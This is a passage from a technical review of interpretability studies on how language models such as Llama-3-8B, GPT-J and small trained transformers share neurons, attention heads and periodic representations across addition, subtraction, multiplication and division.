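If the operations used entirely different neurons in the late layers, a model that performs all four might need many more of them than a model that only adds. Yu and Ananiadou tested how many LLaMA 7B needs for all four. They selected the 500 most important neurons for each one-digit problem in all four operations, this time by comparing the original model with a version fine-tuned on arithmetic. They then deleted all the other neurons in layers 17 to 31, leaving 5%, or about 8,300.

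They then retrained the model on two-digit problems using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They added these parameters only to layer 9, so the remaining late neurons kept the same input patterns and output vectors.

| Model | Accuracy on two-digit problems |
|---|---|
| Original LLaMA 7B | 62.9% |
| Retrained without pruning | 89.3% |
| Retrained after keeping the selected 5% | 82.3% |
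| Retrained after keeping a random 5% | 17.1% |

The random version shows that retraining can't make just any 5% of the late neurons sufficient. The selected neurons must also recur across many problems. Judging by the percentages, the removal tests seem to have included at least 115 one-digit problems (76 additions and subtractions and 39 divisions). If the pruning used at least as many and each problem had its own 500 neurons, the total would be at least 57,500, about seven times the number that remained.

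But the neurons could recur only within each operation. Four separate sets of about 2,000 neurons would fit into the remaining 5% as well as one general set would. The training also covered all four operations, and it could have changed the information that reaches the late neurons, making one operation rely on neurons it hardly used before.

The overall accuracy also doesn't show differences between operations. Pruning lowered accuracy by seven percentage points, but if the test had equal numbers of all four kinds of problem, a 28-point drop in one operation could account for the whole loss. To test whether the operations depend on each other's neurons, researchers could select the 5% using only addition problems and measure accuracy on all four operations before any retraining.

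### The same operation in symbols, code and words

Naganna and colleagues asked whether Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B use the same neurons for an addition whether it is written in symbols, as Python code or as a word problem. They didn't compare neurons between operations, but they ran the same tests on each operation separately, so their results show whether some compact set of neurons is equally sufficient for each of the four.

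For each operation and format, they used 100 problems to rank the neurons and another 100 to test them. They first used a fast gradient-based estimate of patching effects to narrow each layer to 2,000 candidates, then patched those individually and kept the top 200 per layer. In the fast stage, they ranked neurons by the mean effect plus one standard deviation. Adding the standard deviation favours neurons whose effects vary, such as those that matter a lot to a few problems and not at all to others, although they explain the ranking as a way to favour large and consistent effects. Favouring such neurons may suit arithmetic well, but it makes the lists depend more on the sampled problems.

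Neurons on all three lists formed the common set for an operation. To test whether the set is sufficient, they mean-ablated all other MLP neurons from layer 16 onward. To test whether it is necessary, they ablated only the set. They also took problems that the model solved as code or words but failed as symbols, and copied the common neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

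| Operation | Neurons in the common set | When only the common neurons remain | Failures repaired by copying activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 784 | Near full performance with about 100 to 500 neurons per layer | Over 97% |
| Subtraction | 803 | Near full performance with about 100 to 500 neurons per layer | Over 97% |
| Multiplication | 733 | More gradual improvement as neurons are added | 80–85% |
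| Division | 768 | More gradual improvement as neurons are added | About 90% from words, less consistent from code |

The figure of 100 to 500 neurons may be the length of the three lists before taking their overlap, in which case the sets of common neurons were smaller. In the necessity test, ablating the common neurons quickly lowered faithfulness in every operation. Every test used random sets of equal size as a control. Ablating the random sets had little effect, keeping only them preserved less performance than keeping only the common neurons, and copying their activations repaired almost nothing. The two smaller models showed the same trends.

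The sufficiency test needs the random sets for comparison because even an empty set of late neurons might score above zero on faithfulness. Naganna and colleagues set the zero point by ablating every head and MLP neuron, but their test leaves the heads and the early layers intact.

Copying activations is weaker evidence of a common mechanism than the other two tests. In the successful run, the late neurons already push the output towards the correct answer, and each neuron's output vector is the same in any prompt. Inserting their activations could therefore make the model give that answer even if the failed run normally used other neurons. The ablation tests don't have this weakness, because they show what each format depends on.

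Division seems to need more neurons than addition in both Naganna and colleagues' results and Yu and Ananiadou's, even though the models and methods differ. This is surprising for Llama-3-8B, where six heads were enough for division and the answers vary less than in any other operation. The averages used for ablation may be one reason. If they were computed from problems with randomly chosen operands, most of the quotients were 0 or 1, so the ablated neurons may bias the model towards those answers. This bias would have a larger effect when fewer neurons are left intact.

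Multiplication using more neurons would be consistent with it using more heads. The multiplication problems also come from a smaller set, with only 2,520 operand pairs. Llama-3-8B solved 75.4% of them when they were written as symbols and 96.9% when they were written as code, so it can often find a product that it gets wrong when given the bare expression.

Switching from "12 + 34 =" to a word problem might change the list of important neurons about as much as switching to "12 × 34 =". If the 784 neurons common to all three formats of addition come from lists of 3,200, they make up about a quarter of each list. If each change of format removed neurons independently, any two formats would share about half, which is close to the 54% overlap between operations. This comparison is rough, because the studies ranked neurons differently and Naganna and colleagues don't give the overlap between pairs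 of formats in these sets. They could easily test it, since they already have the lists for all four operations in all three formats.

### Reading all four answers with one probe

Even if the four operations use different neurons, those neurons could represent their results in a common form. Naganna and colleagues trained one linear probe per layer to identify the answer at the final position, using correct additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions together. For problems written in symbols, probe accuracy in Llama-3-8B first exceeded 50% at layer 19 and peaked at 92.4% at layer 29, with 990 possible answers.

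The results of all four operations must share a common form by the last layer, because the same unembedding matrix turns every result into a token. A common form at layer 19 is more informative, because in Yan's study of the instruction-tuned version of this model, sums became the top prediction only from layer 23.

With thousands of dimensions available, the probe could also have learned several patterns for the same number, such as one for 158 after an addition and another for 158 after a subtraction. Training it on three operations and testing it on the fourth could rule this out. The closest evidence comes from Juan and colleagues, who found a large overlap between the directions for sums and differences in Gemma4-12B. But they found it in a late layer, and it doesn't show whether the same neurons produced the answers.

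## When two operations share a component, does it do the same work in both?

Removing a neuron may harm both addition and subtraction even if it does different work in each. In Llama-3-8B, any two operations share at least half of their important late neurons, but this doesn't show what the shared neurons do. A shared neuron might respond to the second operand in both operations, to the result in both, or to one pattern in additions and an unrelated one in subtractions. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to compare what activates the neuron under each operator, but the main studies of arithmetic neurons describe them under one operator at a time. The clearest evidence that neurons do the same work in different tasks comes only from addition problems, some with numbers and others with months, weekdays or hours.

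### What can differ between operators

A neuron's output vector is the same in every prompt, so only its activation can depend on the operator. If the vector favours the numbers from 150 to 180, it favours them in a multiplication as much as in a subtraction, provided that the neuron is active. These are some of the ways in which addition and subtraction could share a neuron:

| What activates the neuron | In addition | In subtraction | Is it the same work? |
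|---|---|---|---|
| A second operand ending in 8 | 90 + 68 | 226 − 68 | The neuron supplies the same fact, but later layers must use it differently |
| A result between 150 and 180 | 90 + 68 | 226 − 68 | Yes |
| Two equal operands | 70 + 70 | 70 − 70 | Not if the neuron promotes an answer, since the answers are 140 and 0 |
| A different pattern for each operator | Results above 200 | Even first operands | No |

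It is harder for a neuron to respond to the result under both operators than to respond to an operand. The neuron's input patterns are also fixed, so it can respond the same way to 90 + 68 and 226 − 68 only if its input already depends on the operator. This could happen if earlier layers had combined the operands into a representation of 158 that is the same for addition and subtraction. Neurons in the last layers are therefore better candidates for doing the same work in several operations than the neurons that first combine the operands.

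### Labels for one operator at a time

Nikankin and colleagues classified the important neurons of Llama-3-8B by recording each neuron's activation for every pair of operands under one operator. To test for a heuristic that promotes answers directly, they multiplied each activation by the score that the neuron's output vector gives to the correct answer. For each candidate description, such as "the result is between 150 and 180", they counted the $k$ problems that fit it and then took the $k$ problems with the highest values. They gave the neuron that label if more than about 60% of these top problems fit the description. A neuron could have several labels, and 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operator had at least one.

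Most of the labels describe either an operand or the result. They cover a range of values, a remainder (such as even numbers), or a pattern of digits (such as a 5 in the tens place). Here are some of the published examples:

| Neuron | Operator | Label | Numbers that its output vector favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, neuron 10226 | Addition | First operand from 0 to 50 | No obvious pattern (922, 169, 322) |
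| Layer 17, neuron 1463 | Addition | An operand that leaves 2 when divided by 5 | Mostly numbers ending in 2 |
| Layer 29, neuron 1647 | Subtraction | Result divisible by 8 | Multiples of 16 (192, 384, 288) |
| Layer 30, neuron 8806 | Subtraction | Equal operands; result 0 | 0 and other small numbers |
| Layer 31, neuron 9208 | Addition | Result from 240 to 270 | 250 to 259 |

The neurons in layers 16 and 17 don't favour the correct sums. Nikankin and colleagues call such neurons indirect heuristics, and think they often supply features that later layers use. A record that an operand ends in 2 or 7 would be useful for any of the four operations. The neuron in layer 29 could also be useful beyond subtraction, because 192, 384 and 288 are each the product of many pairs of numbers, but its label only describes what it does when the model subtracts.

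A neuron's label can be ambiguous until someone tests the neuron on another operator. Neuron 8806 in layer 30 is labeled as responding both to equal operands and to a result of 0, and subtraction can't show which label is right because its result is 0 exactly when the operands are equal. Integer division can separate the two, since a neuron that responds to equal operands should be active on 50 ÷ 50, where it would wrongly promote 0, while one that responds to a result of 0 should be active on 3 ÷ 50, where promoting 0 would help.

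The neuron that responds to subtractions with results from 150 to 180 has the same ambiguity. It might be responding to the result, or to the first operand exceeding the second by 150 to 180. Testing it on additions would distinguish the two, because only the result is in that range for 90 + 68, and only the difference between the operands is in that range for 226 + 68.

Equal operands also show why one neuron can't always help with every operation. Nikankin and colleagues note that the numbers favoured by neurons that respond to equal operands depend on the operator. Equal operands give $2a$ in addition, 0 in subtraction, $a^2$ in multiplication and 1 in division. A neuron that promotes 0 for 70 − 70 can't use the same output vector to promote 1 for 70 ÷ 70, so at best it could stay inactive for the division.

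A neuron on two operators' lists is classified once for each operator. Comparing its two labels would be a quick test of whether its work changes, but some labels would differ only because the definitions do. Nikankin and colleagues defined one type, the multi-result heuristic, only for division. These neurons promote two to four unrelated quotients, such as 4, 5 and 7. The same neuron might promote the same three numbers in subtraction, but there it could only get a different label, such as one for results from 0 to 10. The narrowest range allowed is also 2 for division but 10 for the other operations. Comparing the neuron's activations would avoid this problem.

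A neuron with a general function can also be mistaken for one that is specific to one or two operations. With operands from 0 to 300, 5,146 additions and 4,216 subtractions have a result between 150 and 180, but only 203 multiplications and 32 integer divisions do. A neuron that responded to results in this range under every operator would have almost no effect on an average over 100 random divisions. It would probably be missing from division's list, even though it would do the same work in the few divisions with such results.

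### Neurons that add both numbers and months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, compared individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B across tasks. They gave the model questions such as "what month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock, and ordinary additions of numbers from 1 to 100. To answer the month question, the model seems to compute 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February, even though it represents months in a circle and could in principle find the answer by moving around that circle.

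Their evidence came from a form of patching that swaps only part of the state. For each task, they trained a set of up to 16 directions so that swapping the state along them between two prompts would also swap the answers. When they inserted this part of the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they inserted the same part from a question about months into an addition, the model gave the expected sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. It never answered these additions with a month.

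They then looked for the neurons that write the sum in layer 18, where the operands are first combined. They scored each neuron by how much of its output vector lies along the directions for a task:

$$\omega_{\text{task}}(n) = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{R}_{\text{task}}^{\top}\mathbf{v}_n \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_n \rVert}$$

The columns of $\mathbf{R}_{\text{task}}$ are the trained directions. With a threshold of 0.4, chosen by eye, 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons qualified for number addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All the neurons for the other three tasks were among the 28 for addition, except one hours neuron.

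This score depends only on where a neuron writes, so Feucht and colleagues also tested whether the model needs the 28. The table gives the model's accuracy when they kept only those neurons in layer 18, set them to zero, or reversed the sign of their activations:

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept | The 28 zeroed | Signs reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, operands 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
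| Months, 1 to 12 ahead | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays, 1 to 7 ahead | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Hours, 1 to 24 ahead | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |

Zeroing the other 14,308 neurons in the layer did far less harm than zeroing these 28, so the damage doesn't come just from removing part of a layer. The result depends somewhat on wording. When the hours question was about the time of a flight, zeroing the other neurons cut accuracy from 39.5% to 20.3%, and zeroing the 28 cut it to 23.0%. For that question, the rest of the layer seems to matter about as much as these 28.

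The neurons also behave similarly in all four tasks. Each one's activation rises and falls as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. These periods suit decimal numbers rather than a 7-day week or a 12-month year. Neuron 8409, for example, has a period of 10 and responds similarly to "seven hours after 06:00" and "seven months after June", which both require 6 + 7. Only number addition uses the two neurons with a period of 100, presumably because sums in the other tasks stay below 100.

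Even so, the neurons use their inputs differently across tasks. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons use one of their two input patterns mainly for the starting time and the other mainly for the number of hours to add. In number addition, both patterns of every neuron respond to both operands. The neurons write the same kind of information in both tasks, but the operands may reach them in a different form.

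The weekday results are also less clear than those for the other tasks. Inserting the state from a weekday question into an addition gave numbers that were consistently four too high, as if Monday were 5. Feucht and colleagues couldn't fully explain how the model numbers the days, although the ablations show that it needs the same neurons for weekday questions.

These problems are all additions, so they show that one function serves several kinds of operand. They don't show whether it also serves other operators, and the study didn't include problems such as "four months before July".

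### Could the addition neurons subtract?

Arithmetic itself suggests how they could. For any period $T$, let $\theta = 2\pi/T$. Then

$$\cos\theta(a \pm b) = \cos\theta a\,\cos\theta b \mp \sin\theta a\,\sin\theta b$$

If a model represents its operands by sines and cosines, it can turn addition into subtraction by reversing the sign of $\sin\theta b$. In 226 − 68 = 158, for example, subtracting 68 has the same effect on the last digit as adding a number that ends in 2, since 6 + 2 = 8. An earlier layer could reverse the sign whenever the operator is a minus, and the neurons used for addition could then compute the result.

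Neurons with a period of 2 wouldn't need the change, because $a + b$ and $a - b$ are always both even or both odd. Feucht and colleagues found two such neurons. One is active when an even and an odd number are added, and the other when both numbers are even. Zeroing both neurons moved some of the model's probability from the correct answer to its neighbours. These neurons could do the same work in subtraction, but not in multiplication. An even number times an odd number is even, so the first neuron would favour wrong products if it behaved as it does in addition.

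The closest test of periodic features on several operators is in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, mostly on GPT-J. In its account, the model represents a number $a$ as a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles of different periods:

$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

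The four periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ is a matrix fitted to the model's states. When the model adds, attention heads move the operands' helices to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into the answer token.

The experiment replaced the state at the operand $a$ in one problem with the state for a different value of $a$, and measured how far the logit of the corresponding answer rose. It then repeated this with the fitted helix in place of the real state, and with a polynomial in $a$ that has the same number of terms. These are the largest increases at any layer:

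| Problem | Real state | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, without the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.84 |

The helix reproduces most of the effect in addition and nearly all of it in subtraction, and does more than twice as well as the polynomial. In division it does no better than the polynomial, so the circles seem to add little there, which makes sense because the whole part of $a ÷ 5$ depends mainly on how large $a$ is. The nine directions in which the states vary most also did better than the helix, with 5.24 in division and 6.65 in multiplication, so the model may use some other feature of the operand in these problems.

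Because $a$ comes before the operator in these problems, addition and division can use different parts of the same representation of $a$. But each problem has its own fitted helix, and the other number is fixed in every problem except addition. The comparison therefore shows that the same kind of feature matters for several operators, but it doesn't show that the same neurons process it.

The paper's analysis of neurons covers only addition. It modelled the input to 4,587 important neurons as a combination of periodic functions of $a$, $b$ and $a + b$. Using the fitted values in place of the real ones kept about 75% of the performance. Neurons before layer 19 depended mostly on $a$ and $b$, and later ones mostly on $a + b$. Testing the same neurons on subtraction would show whether the later ones depend on $a - b$ instead. If they did, with the same period and the same output, they would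 be doing the same work in both operations.

### Separate groups for separate digits

Baeumel and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B uses separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds in both addition and subtraction. The two operations could still use different neurons for the same digit position.

The two operations' groups probably overlap more than the reported figures suggest. In layer 20, the reported percentages correspond to three shared tens neurons whether the lists contain 50, 100 or 1,000 neurons, but two lists of 1,000 from this layer would share about 70 by chance. Several other layers have the same problem, so the lists were probably shorter than stated, which would make the reported percentages too low.

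Baeumel and colleagues also plotted the activations of some high-ranking neurons against individual digits. In the units group, one neuron in layer 15 responds to a second operand ending in 2, one in layer 19 to even results, and one in layer 21 to results ending in 6. A neuron in the hundreds group responds to results from 900 to 999. They suggest that the heuristics Nikankin and colleagues found may be parts of these digit groups. But they don't compare any neuron's activations across the two operators, so it isn't clear whether the neuron for results ending in 6 would respond to 347 − 231 as well as to 345 + 231.

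Their swapping method could answer this if the activations came from a different operation. For example, 767 + 211 = 978 and 347 − 231 = 116 both have operands ending in 7 and 1. Researchers could take the activations of addition's units group from the sum and insert them into the subtraction. If the neurons promote a final digit in both operations, the answer should change from 116 to 118. If they only supply the digits 7 and 1 for later layers to combine, it should stay at 116. An unchanged answer could also mean that subtraction ignores these neurons, so researchers would have to check separately that removing them harms subtraction.

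Carrying and borrowing need a separate test because Baeumel and colleagues mostly used problems without either, which excludes cases like 226 − 68. When they inserted the units group's activations from 347 + 415, which has a carry, into 347 + 231, the probability of 572, which has the new units digit but no carry, rose much more than that of 582, which has both. Other components therefore probably handle carries, and these could differ between addition and subtraction even if the digit groups are the same.

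### Is a head the right unit to compare?

A neuron can write along only one direction, but an attention head's output in Llama-3-8B can vary in up to 128. L15H13, which copies the second operand in all four operations, could write that operand's last digit along some of these directions and its approximate size along others. Addition might need both, while integer division might depend mostly on the size. Removing the head would then harm both operations, even though they would be using different parts of its output.

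*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, gives a more general form of this objection. It studied small transformers trained on artificial sequences that require several independent predictions, which the models store in separate directions. A head can contribute to several of these predictions, and several heads can jointly produce one. Only the heads' combined output has to be right, so the computation can be divided between them in many ways.

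Two arithmetic operations may use the same head for different computations, or get the same information from different heads.

Artificial sequences can't show how often this happens in a language model. But *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* classes four of GPT-J's 20 most important heads for addition as mixed, so even within a single operation, some heads both move the operands and take part in later steps.

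Researchers could also apply the partial swaps that Feucht and colleagues used on the model's state to the output of L15H13. They could find the directions in that output that control the second operand in additions, then swap the output along only those directions between two subtractions, two multiplications or two divisions. If the answer changed as though the second operand had changed, the operation would be using the same information from the head. If only a swap of the whole output had this effect, the operation would be using something else that the head carries.

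## What do small models trained on both addition and subtraction share?

Small transformers trained to add and subtract use many of the same parts for both operations. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) turned addition models into models that could also subtract. One of these models used 39 of the 48 parts inherited from its addition model for more than one kind of problem. The shared attention heads mostly attend to pairs of digits, such as the 6 and the 8 in 226 − 068, while other heads attend to the operator and the answer's sign.

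A model with 12 heads is small enough for researchers to test every head and MLP layer at every position. They can also train one model to add, another to subtract and a third to do both, and then compare them.

Quirke and colleagues trained more than 40 models, most with two or three layers and three or four heads per layer, on numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Each digit was a separate token, and zeros filled the unused places. Every training batch contained new problems, including extra ones with long chains of carries or borrows, which are rare in random samples. A typical run used 1 to 4 million problems. Since there are 10 billion possible additions of two five-digit numbers, the models couldn't simply memorise the answers.

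### Sums, carries, differences and borrows

Quirke and colleagues divide the problems into three classes: additions, subtractions with a positive answer and subtractions with a negative answer. The last two differ because a model can solve 68 − 226 by subtracting the first number from the second and putting a minus sign in front. Each class has its own version of the same few sub-tasks. If $a_n$ and $b_n$ are the operands' digits in place $n$, counting from the units, these are:

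| Sub-task | Addition | Subtraction, positive answer | Subtraction, negative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the basic digit | $(a_n + b_n) \bmod 10$ | $(a_n - b_n) \bmod 10$ | $(b_n - a_n) \bmod 10$ |
| Detect a carry or borrow | $a_n + b_n \ge 10$ | $a_n < b_n$ | $b_n < a_n$ |
| Detect a pair that passes on a carry or borrow from the place below | $a_n + b_n = 9$ | $a_n = b_n$ | $a_n = b_n$ |

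The final digit is the basic digit plus any carry, or minus any borrow, from the place below. With three-digit numbers, one problem of each class works like this:

| Step | 226 + 068 | 226 − 068 | 068 − 226 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Plus | Plus, because 2 > 0 in the hundreds | Minus, because 0 < 2 in the hundreds |
| Units | 6 + 8 gives 4, with a carry | 6 − 8 gives 8, with a borrow | 6 − 8 gives 8, with a borrow |
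| Tens | 2 + 6 gives 8; the carry makes it 9 | 2 − 6 gives 6, with a borrow; the earlier borrow makes it 5 | 2 − 6 gives 6, with a borrow; the earlier borrow makes it 5 |
| Hundreds | 2 + 0 gives 2 | 2 − 0 gives 2; the borrow makes it 1 | 2 − 0 gives 2; the borrow makes it 1 |
| Answer | +294 | +158 | −158 |

All three problems require the model to combine the digits in matching places. The basic digit always comes from a table that maps each of the 100 possible digit pairs to one of ten digits. Quirke and colleagues think this common structure is why training could adapt addition heads to subtraction.

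The models write the highest digit first, so they need to know about carries before they have written the digits that cause them. In 55555 + 44445 = 100000, the units produce a carry, and every other pair adds up to 9 and passes it on. The first digit of the answer therefore depends on all five pairs. The carry $c_n$ out of place $n$ follows this rule:

$$c_n = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_n + b_n \ge 10, \text{ or if } a_n + b_n = 9 \text{ and } c_{n-1} = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

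Borrows can form the same kind of chain, as in 100000 − 000001 = 099999.

A one-layer model got 12,621 five-digit additions wrong per million because it couldn't follow long chains of carries. Quirke and Barez had described this weakness in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023). They found it again in a second one-layer model that used the same sub-tasks but had a different random seed, optimisation algorithm and answer format, so the weakness is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Five-digit models with two layers and three heads per layer made no errors in a million additions.

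Quirke and colleagues examined several two-layer addition models and found the same method in all of them, but not always in the same heads. Some models used two heads for each digit sum, and others used one. Some relied entirely on the three-way classification of digit pairs (carry, possible carry or no carry), and others also had a separate sub-task for simple carries. This variation in heads may also explain some of the differences between pretrained models.

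### Choosing the sign

A mixed model must write a plus or minus sign before the digits of a subtraction answer, so it has to compare the operands first. The larger operand is the one with the larger digit at the highest place where the two differ. Comparing digits also identifies borrows. If $a_n < b_n$, there is a borrow when the answer is positive, and if $a_n > b_n$, there is a borrow when the answer is negative.

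All the mixed models had components for these comparisons, and the same component often helped with both borrows and the answer's sign. When Quirke and colleagues ablated the comparison components, the sign flipped.

Mixed models also use a cruder clue, which comes from a component that works at the first position, where the model has access to only one digit. Quirke and colleagues suggest that an 8 or a 9 there makes a positive answer more likely. The clue is sometimes wrong, so even a model that makes very few errors can combine an exact method with a rule of thumb.

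### How the mixed models learned both operations

Quirke and colleagues trained nine mixed models from scratch and started another 14 from addition models. For each of these 14, they copied the weights of a two-layer addition model into the first layers and heads of a new, usually larger model, then trained the new model on 80% subtraction and 20% addition.

Four of the nine models trained from scratch made fewer than ten errors per million in both operations, as did ten of the 14 that started from an addition model. 13 of the 16 models that only added met that standard. But it isn't clear that starting from an addition model helps. With 10-digit numbers, the model that started from an addition model got 7 subtractions wrong per million, compared with 295 for the model trained from scratch. With 11-digit numbers, the model that started from an addition model got 11,066 *additions* wrong per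 million, compared with none for the model trained from scratch.

Quirke and colleagues also tried to preserve the inherited parts by restoring their original weights every 100 training steps. A model with only the heads restored got 3 additions and 8 subtractions wrong per million. A model with the MLP layers restored as well got 17 additions and 3,120 subtractions wrong per million. They concluded that both methods restrict learning too much, since only the models without restoration quickly learned to do both operations accurately.

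Still, subtraction may be able to use addition's heads almost unchanged but need different MLPs, which would explain the difference between the two results. The evidence is weak because there was only one model of each kind, and the second had fewer heads per layer. Both models also had two additional layers, so subtraction may have largely bypassed the inherited heads.

### Counting what the operations share

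Quirke and colleagues define a node as a head or MLP layer at one position where the model needs it, so a head needed at six positions counts as six nodes. To find out which classes of problem depend on a node, they mean-ablated it and checked which answers changed.

They report the results for one mixed model with 96 nodes, of which 48 came from the addition model. The last column follows from the other two:

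| Class of problem | Nodes it needs, out of 96 | Inherited nodes, out of 48 | New nodes, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 61 | 42 | 19 |
| Subtraction, positive answer | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Subtraction, negative answer | 53 | 29 | 24 |

On average, an inherited node serves 2.3 of the three classes and a new one serves 1.5. Training therefore reused nodes from the addition circuit for subtraction instead of building a separate circuit. If the count of 39 shared nodes refers to this model, about 24 of the inherited nodes serve all three classes, 15 serve two and 9 serve one.

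The overlap alone is weak evidence of sharing, because each operation needs most of the inherited nodes. Addition needs 42 of the 48 and positive-answer subtraction needs 40, so they must have at least 34 in common, and two random selections of these sizes would share 35 on average. Counting whole heads would be even less informative, because the model has so few that both operations are almost bound to use most of them. The tests of individual sub-tasks are better evidence, because they show what the shared nodes contribute to each class.

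Among the six-digit models with two layers and three heads per layer, those trained only on addition used 45 to 52 nodes, and the one trained only on subtraction used 61. A mixed model of the same size, based on an addition model, used 78. If the mixed model needed as many nodes for each operation as the separate models did, the two operations would have to share around 30 nodes.

An addition model and a subtraction model together used about 110 nodes. A mixed model trained from scratch used 80, although it had three layers and four heads per layer, so mixed models don't seem to need inherited weights to use fewer nodes. But some larger mixed models that did inherit weights used as many as 110. Models with spare capacity may share fewer nodes between the two operations, or may spread the same work over more nodes.

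### Which heads do which job

Quirke and colleagues mapped the sub-tasks in a sample six-digit mixed model. Its first layer has four heads, which do the following while the model writes the answer:

| Heads | What they contribute |
|---|---|
| L0H1 and L0H2 | Digit sums for additions and digit differences for both kinds of subtraction |
| L0H0 | Carries; at two positions, also borrows for both kinds of subtraction |
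| L0H3 | The operator and the answer's sign, at each of the last six positions |

L0H1 also works earlier, at the positions of the second operand's digits, where it helps detect carries in addition and compare digits in subtraction. One head can therefore have different functions at different positions as well as for different operators.

The heads that find the basic digit don't seem to have access to the class of the problem, so Quirke and colleagues propose that these heads produce the results for all three classes at once. For the digits 6 and 8, in that order, the results would be 4 for addition, 8 for subtraction with a positive answer, and 2 for subtraction with a negative answer. L0H3 supplies the operator and the sign, which is available because the model has already written it, and the MLP layers then select the right result.

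A simpler possibility is that these heads just pass the 6 and the 8 to the MLPs, which then compute only the result that the problem requires. Ablation alone can't distinguish the two explanations, because a missing digit would harm all three classes as much as a missing result.

In a five-digit addition model, Quirke and colleagues attribute each digit sum or carry to one or two attention heads together with the MLP at that position. But the outputs of some carry heads formed separate clusters for digit pairs that carry, might carry or don't carry, so these heads may do part of the calculation themselves.

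For subtraction, the heads also need to convey the order of the digits, which doesn't matter for addition. An equal mixture of the information from the 6 and the 8 is enough to find their sum, but may not show which digit to subtract from which. The model could solve this by weighting the two digits unequally in one head, or by using two heads that favour different digits. A head inherited from an addition model might therefore have to change slightly even if it still attends to the same pair.

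Under either account, addition and subtraction share the heads that deliver the digits. The study treats each MLP layer as a single component, so neither account shows whether the two operations also share the neurons that produce the result. Given 6 and 8, the neurons that produce a 4 in addition could be completely different from those that produce an 8 in subtraction.

### How much of this applies to pretrained models?

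The shared heads in these models depend on digits having separate tokens. Llama-3-8B has one token for 226, so it has no separate 6 for a head to pair with the 8 of 68. It also produces 158 in one step, so it doesn't need to prepare a carry before writing the first digit. Given the digit groups that Baeumel and colleagues found, it may still divide the calculation by place, but in its MLPs rather than through attention to pairs of digits.

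A small model can subtract without comparing digits. *How does a toy 2 digit subtraction transformer predict the sign of the output?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a one-layer model that completes problems such as "46 − 16 =" with a sign and a number. According to its sequel, *How does a toy 2 digit subtraction transformer predict the difference?*, some of the model's internal values rise and fall in regular waves as either operand increases. The model combines these waves so that the result depends only on the absolute difference between the operands.

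This method is closer to the periodic representations that GPT-J uses for addition than to borrowing from the next digit. The post's model only subtracts, so we can't tell from it whether addition would use the same waves. But it shows that a small transformer can subtract without the sub-tasks that Quirke and colleagues found.

LLaMA2-7B is a better match for the digit-by-digit models because it also reads and writes single digits, and its key heads for addition and subtraction are almost the same. The comparison is still loose, because Quirke and colleagues gave every number in a model the same length, so a head could find matching digits by their positions alone. In ordinary text, the distance between the units digits of two numbers depends on the length of the numbers and the words between them.

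Model size probably also affects how much addition and subtraction share. LLaMA2-7B has 1,024 heads, compared with 12 in a typical mixed model, so it has much less need to use one head for several tasks. In GPT-J, removing one head nearly halves accuracy on subtraction but hardly affects addition. The small models show that the two operations can share most of their parts, but larger models may not share as much.

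The small models' training also rewards exact methods more than training on ordinary text does. They are trained only on arithmetic, with extra examples of the hardest carries, until most of them make almost no errors. For a model trained on general text, many neurons that each respond to a rough numerical pattern may be good enough. Nikankin and colleagues also excluded negative answers from their tests of Llama-3-8B, so their results can't show whether it has anything like the heads that use the answer's sign.

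### Would multiplication and division fit the same scheme?

Quirke and colleagues gave their models tokens for multiplication and division signs for later work, but the models in this study only add and subtract. Most of the small multiplication models mentioned earlier only multiply.

The heads that match digits would probably help less with multiplication. In 226 × 068, the units digit of the answer depends only on 6 × 8, so the model could use the same pair of digits as in addition. But the tens digit depends on 2 × 8, 6 × 6 and the 4 carried from 6 × 8, so the model also needs pairs of digits from different places. Division has no fixed pairs, because each digit of the quotient can depend on the whole divisor. A small model trained on all four operations might therefore share fewer of its digit heads across operations than one that only adds and subtracts, even if the same heads attend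 to the operator in every problem.

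## Are the shared components specific to arithmetic?

All four operations may use a component only because almost every task uses it. Head L15H13 in Llama-3-8B copies the second operand in all four operations, but it might also copy a date in a history question. If so, we would learn something about copying from its presence in all four circuits, but very little about arithmetic. Tests on other tasks suggest that models use their MLP layers for almost everything, while many of the heads and neurons that matter for arithmetic matter much less for other tasks. But no published study seems to have removed the components shared by all four operations while the model did closely matched tasks that require no calculation.

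### Whole MLP layers serve almost every task

Li and Subramani compared six tasks in two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, and in Qwen3-4B. Only one of the tasks was arithmetic:

| Task | What the model has to do | Accuracy of the intact models |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Complete "Compute: 47 + 63 =" | 80–100% |
| Boolean logic | Complete "Evaluate: true and (false or true) =" | 57–88% |
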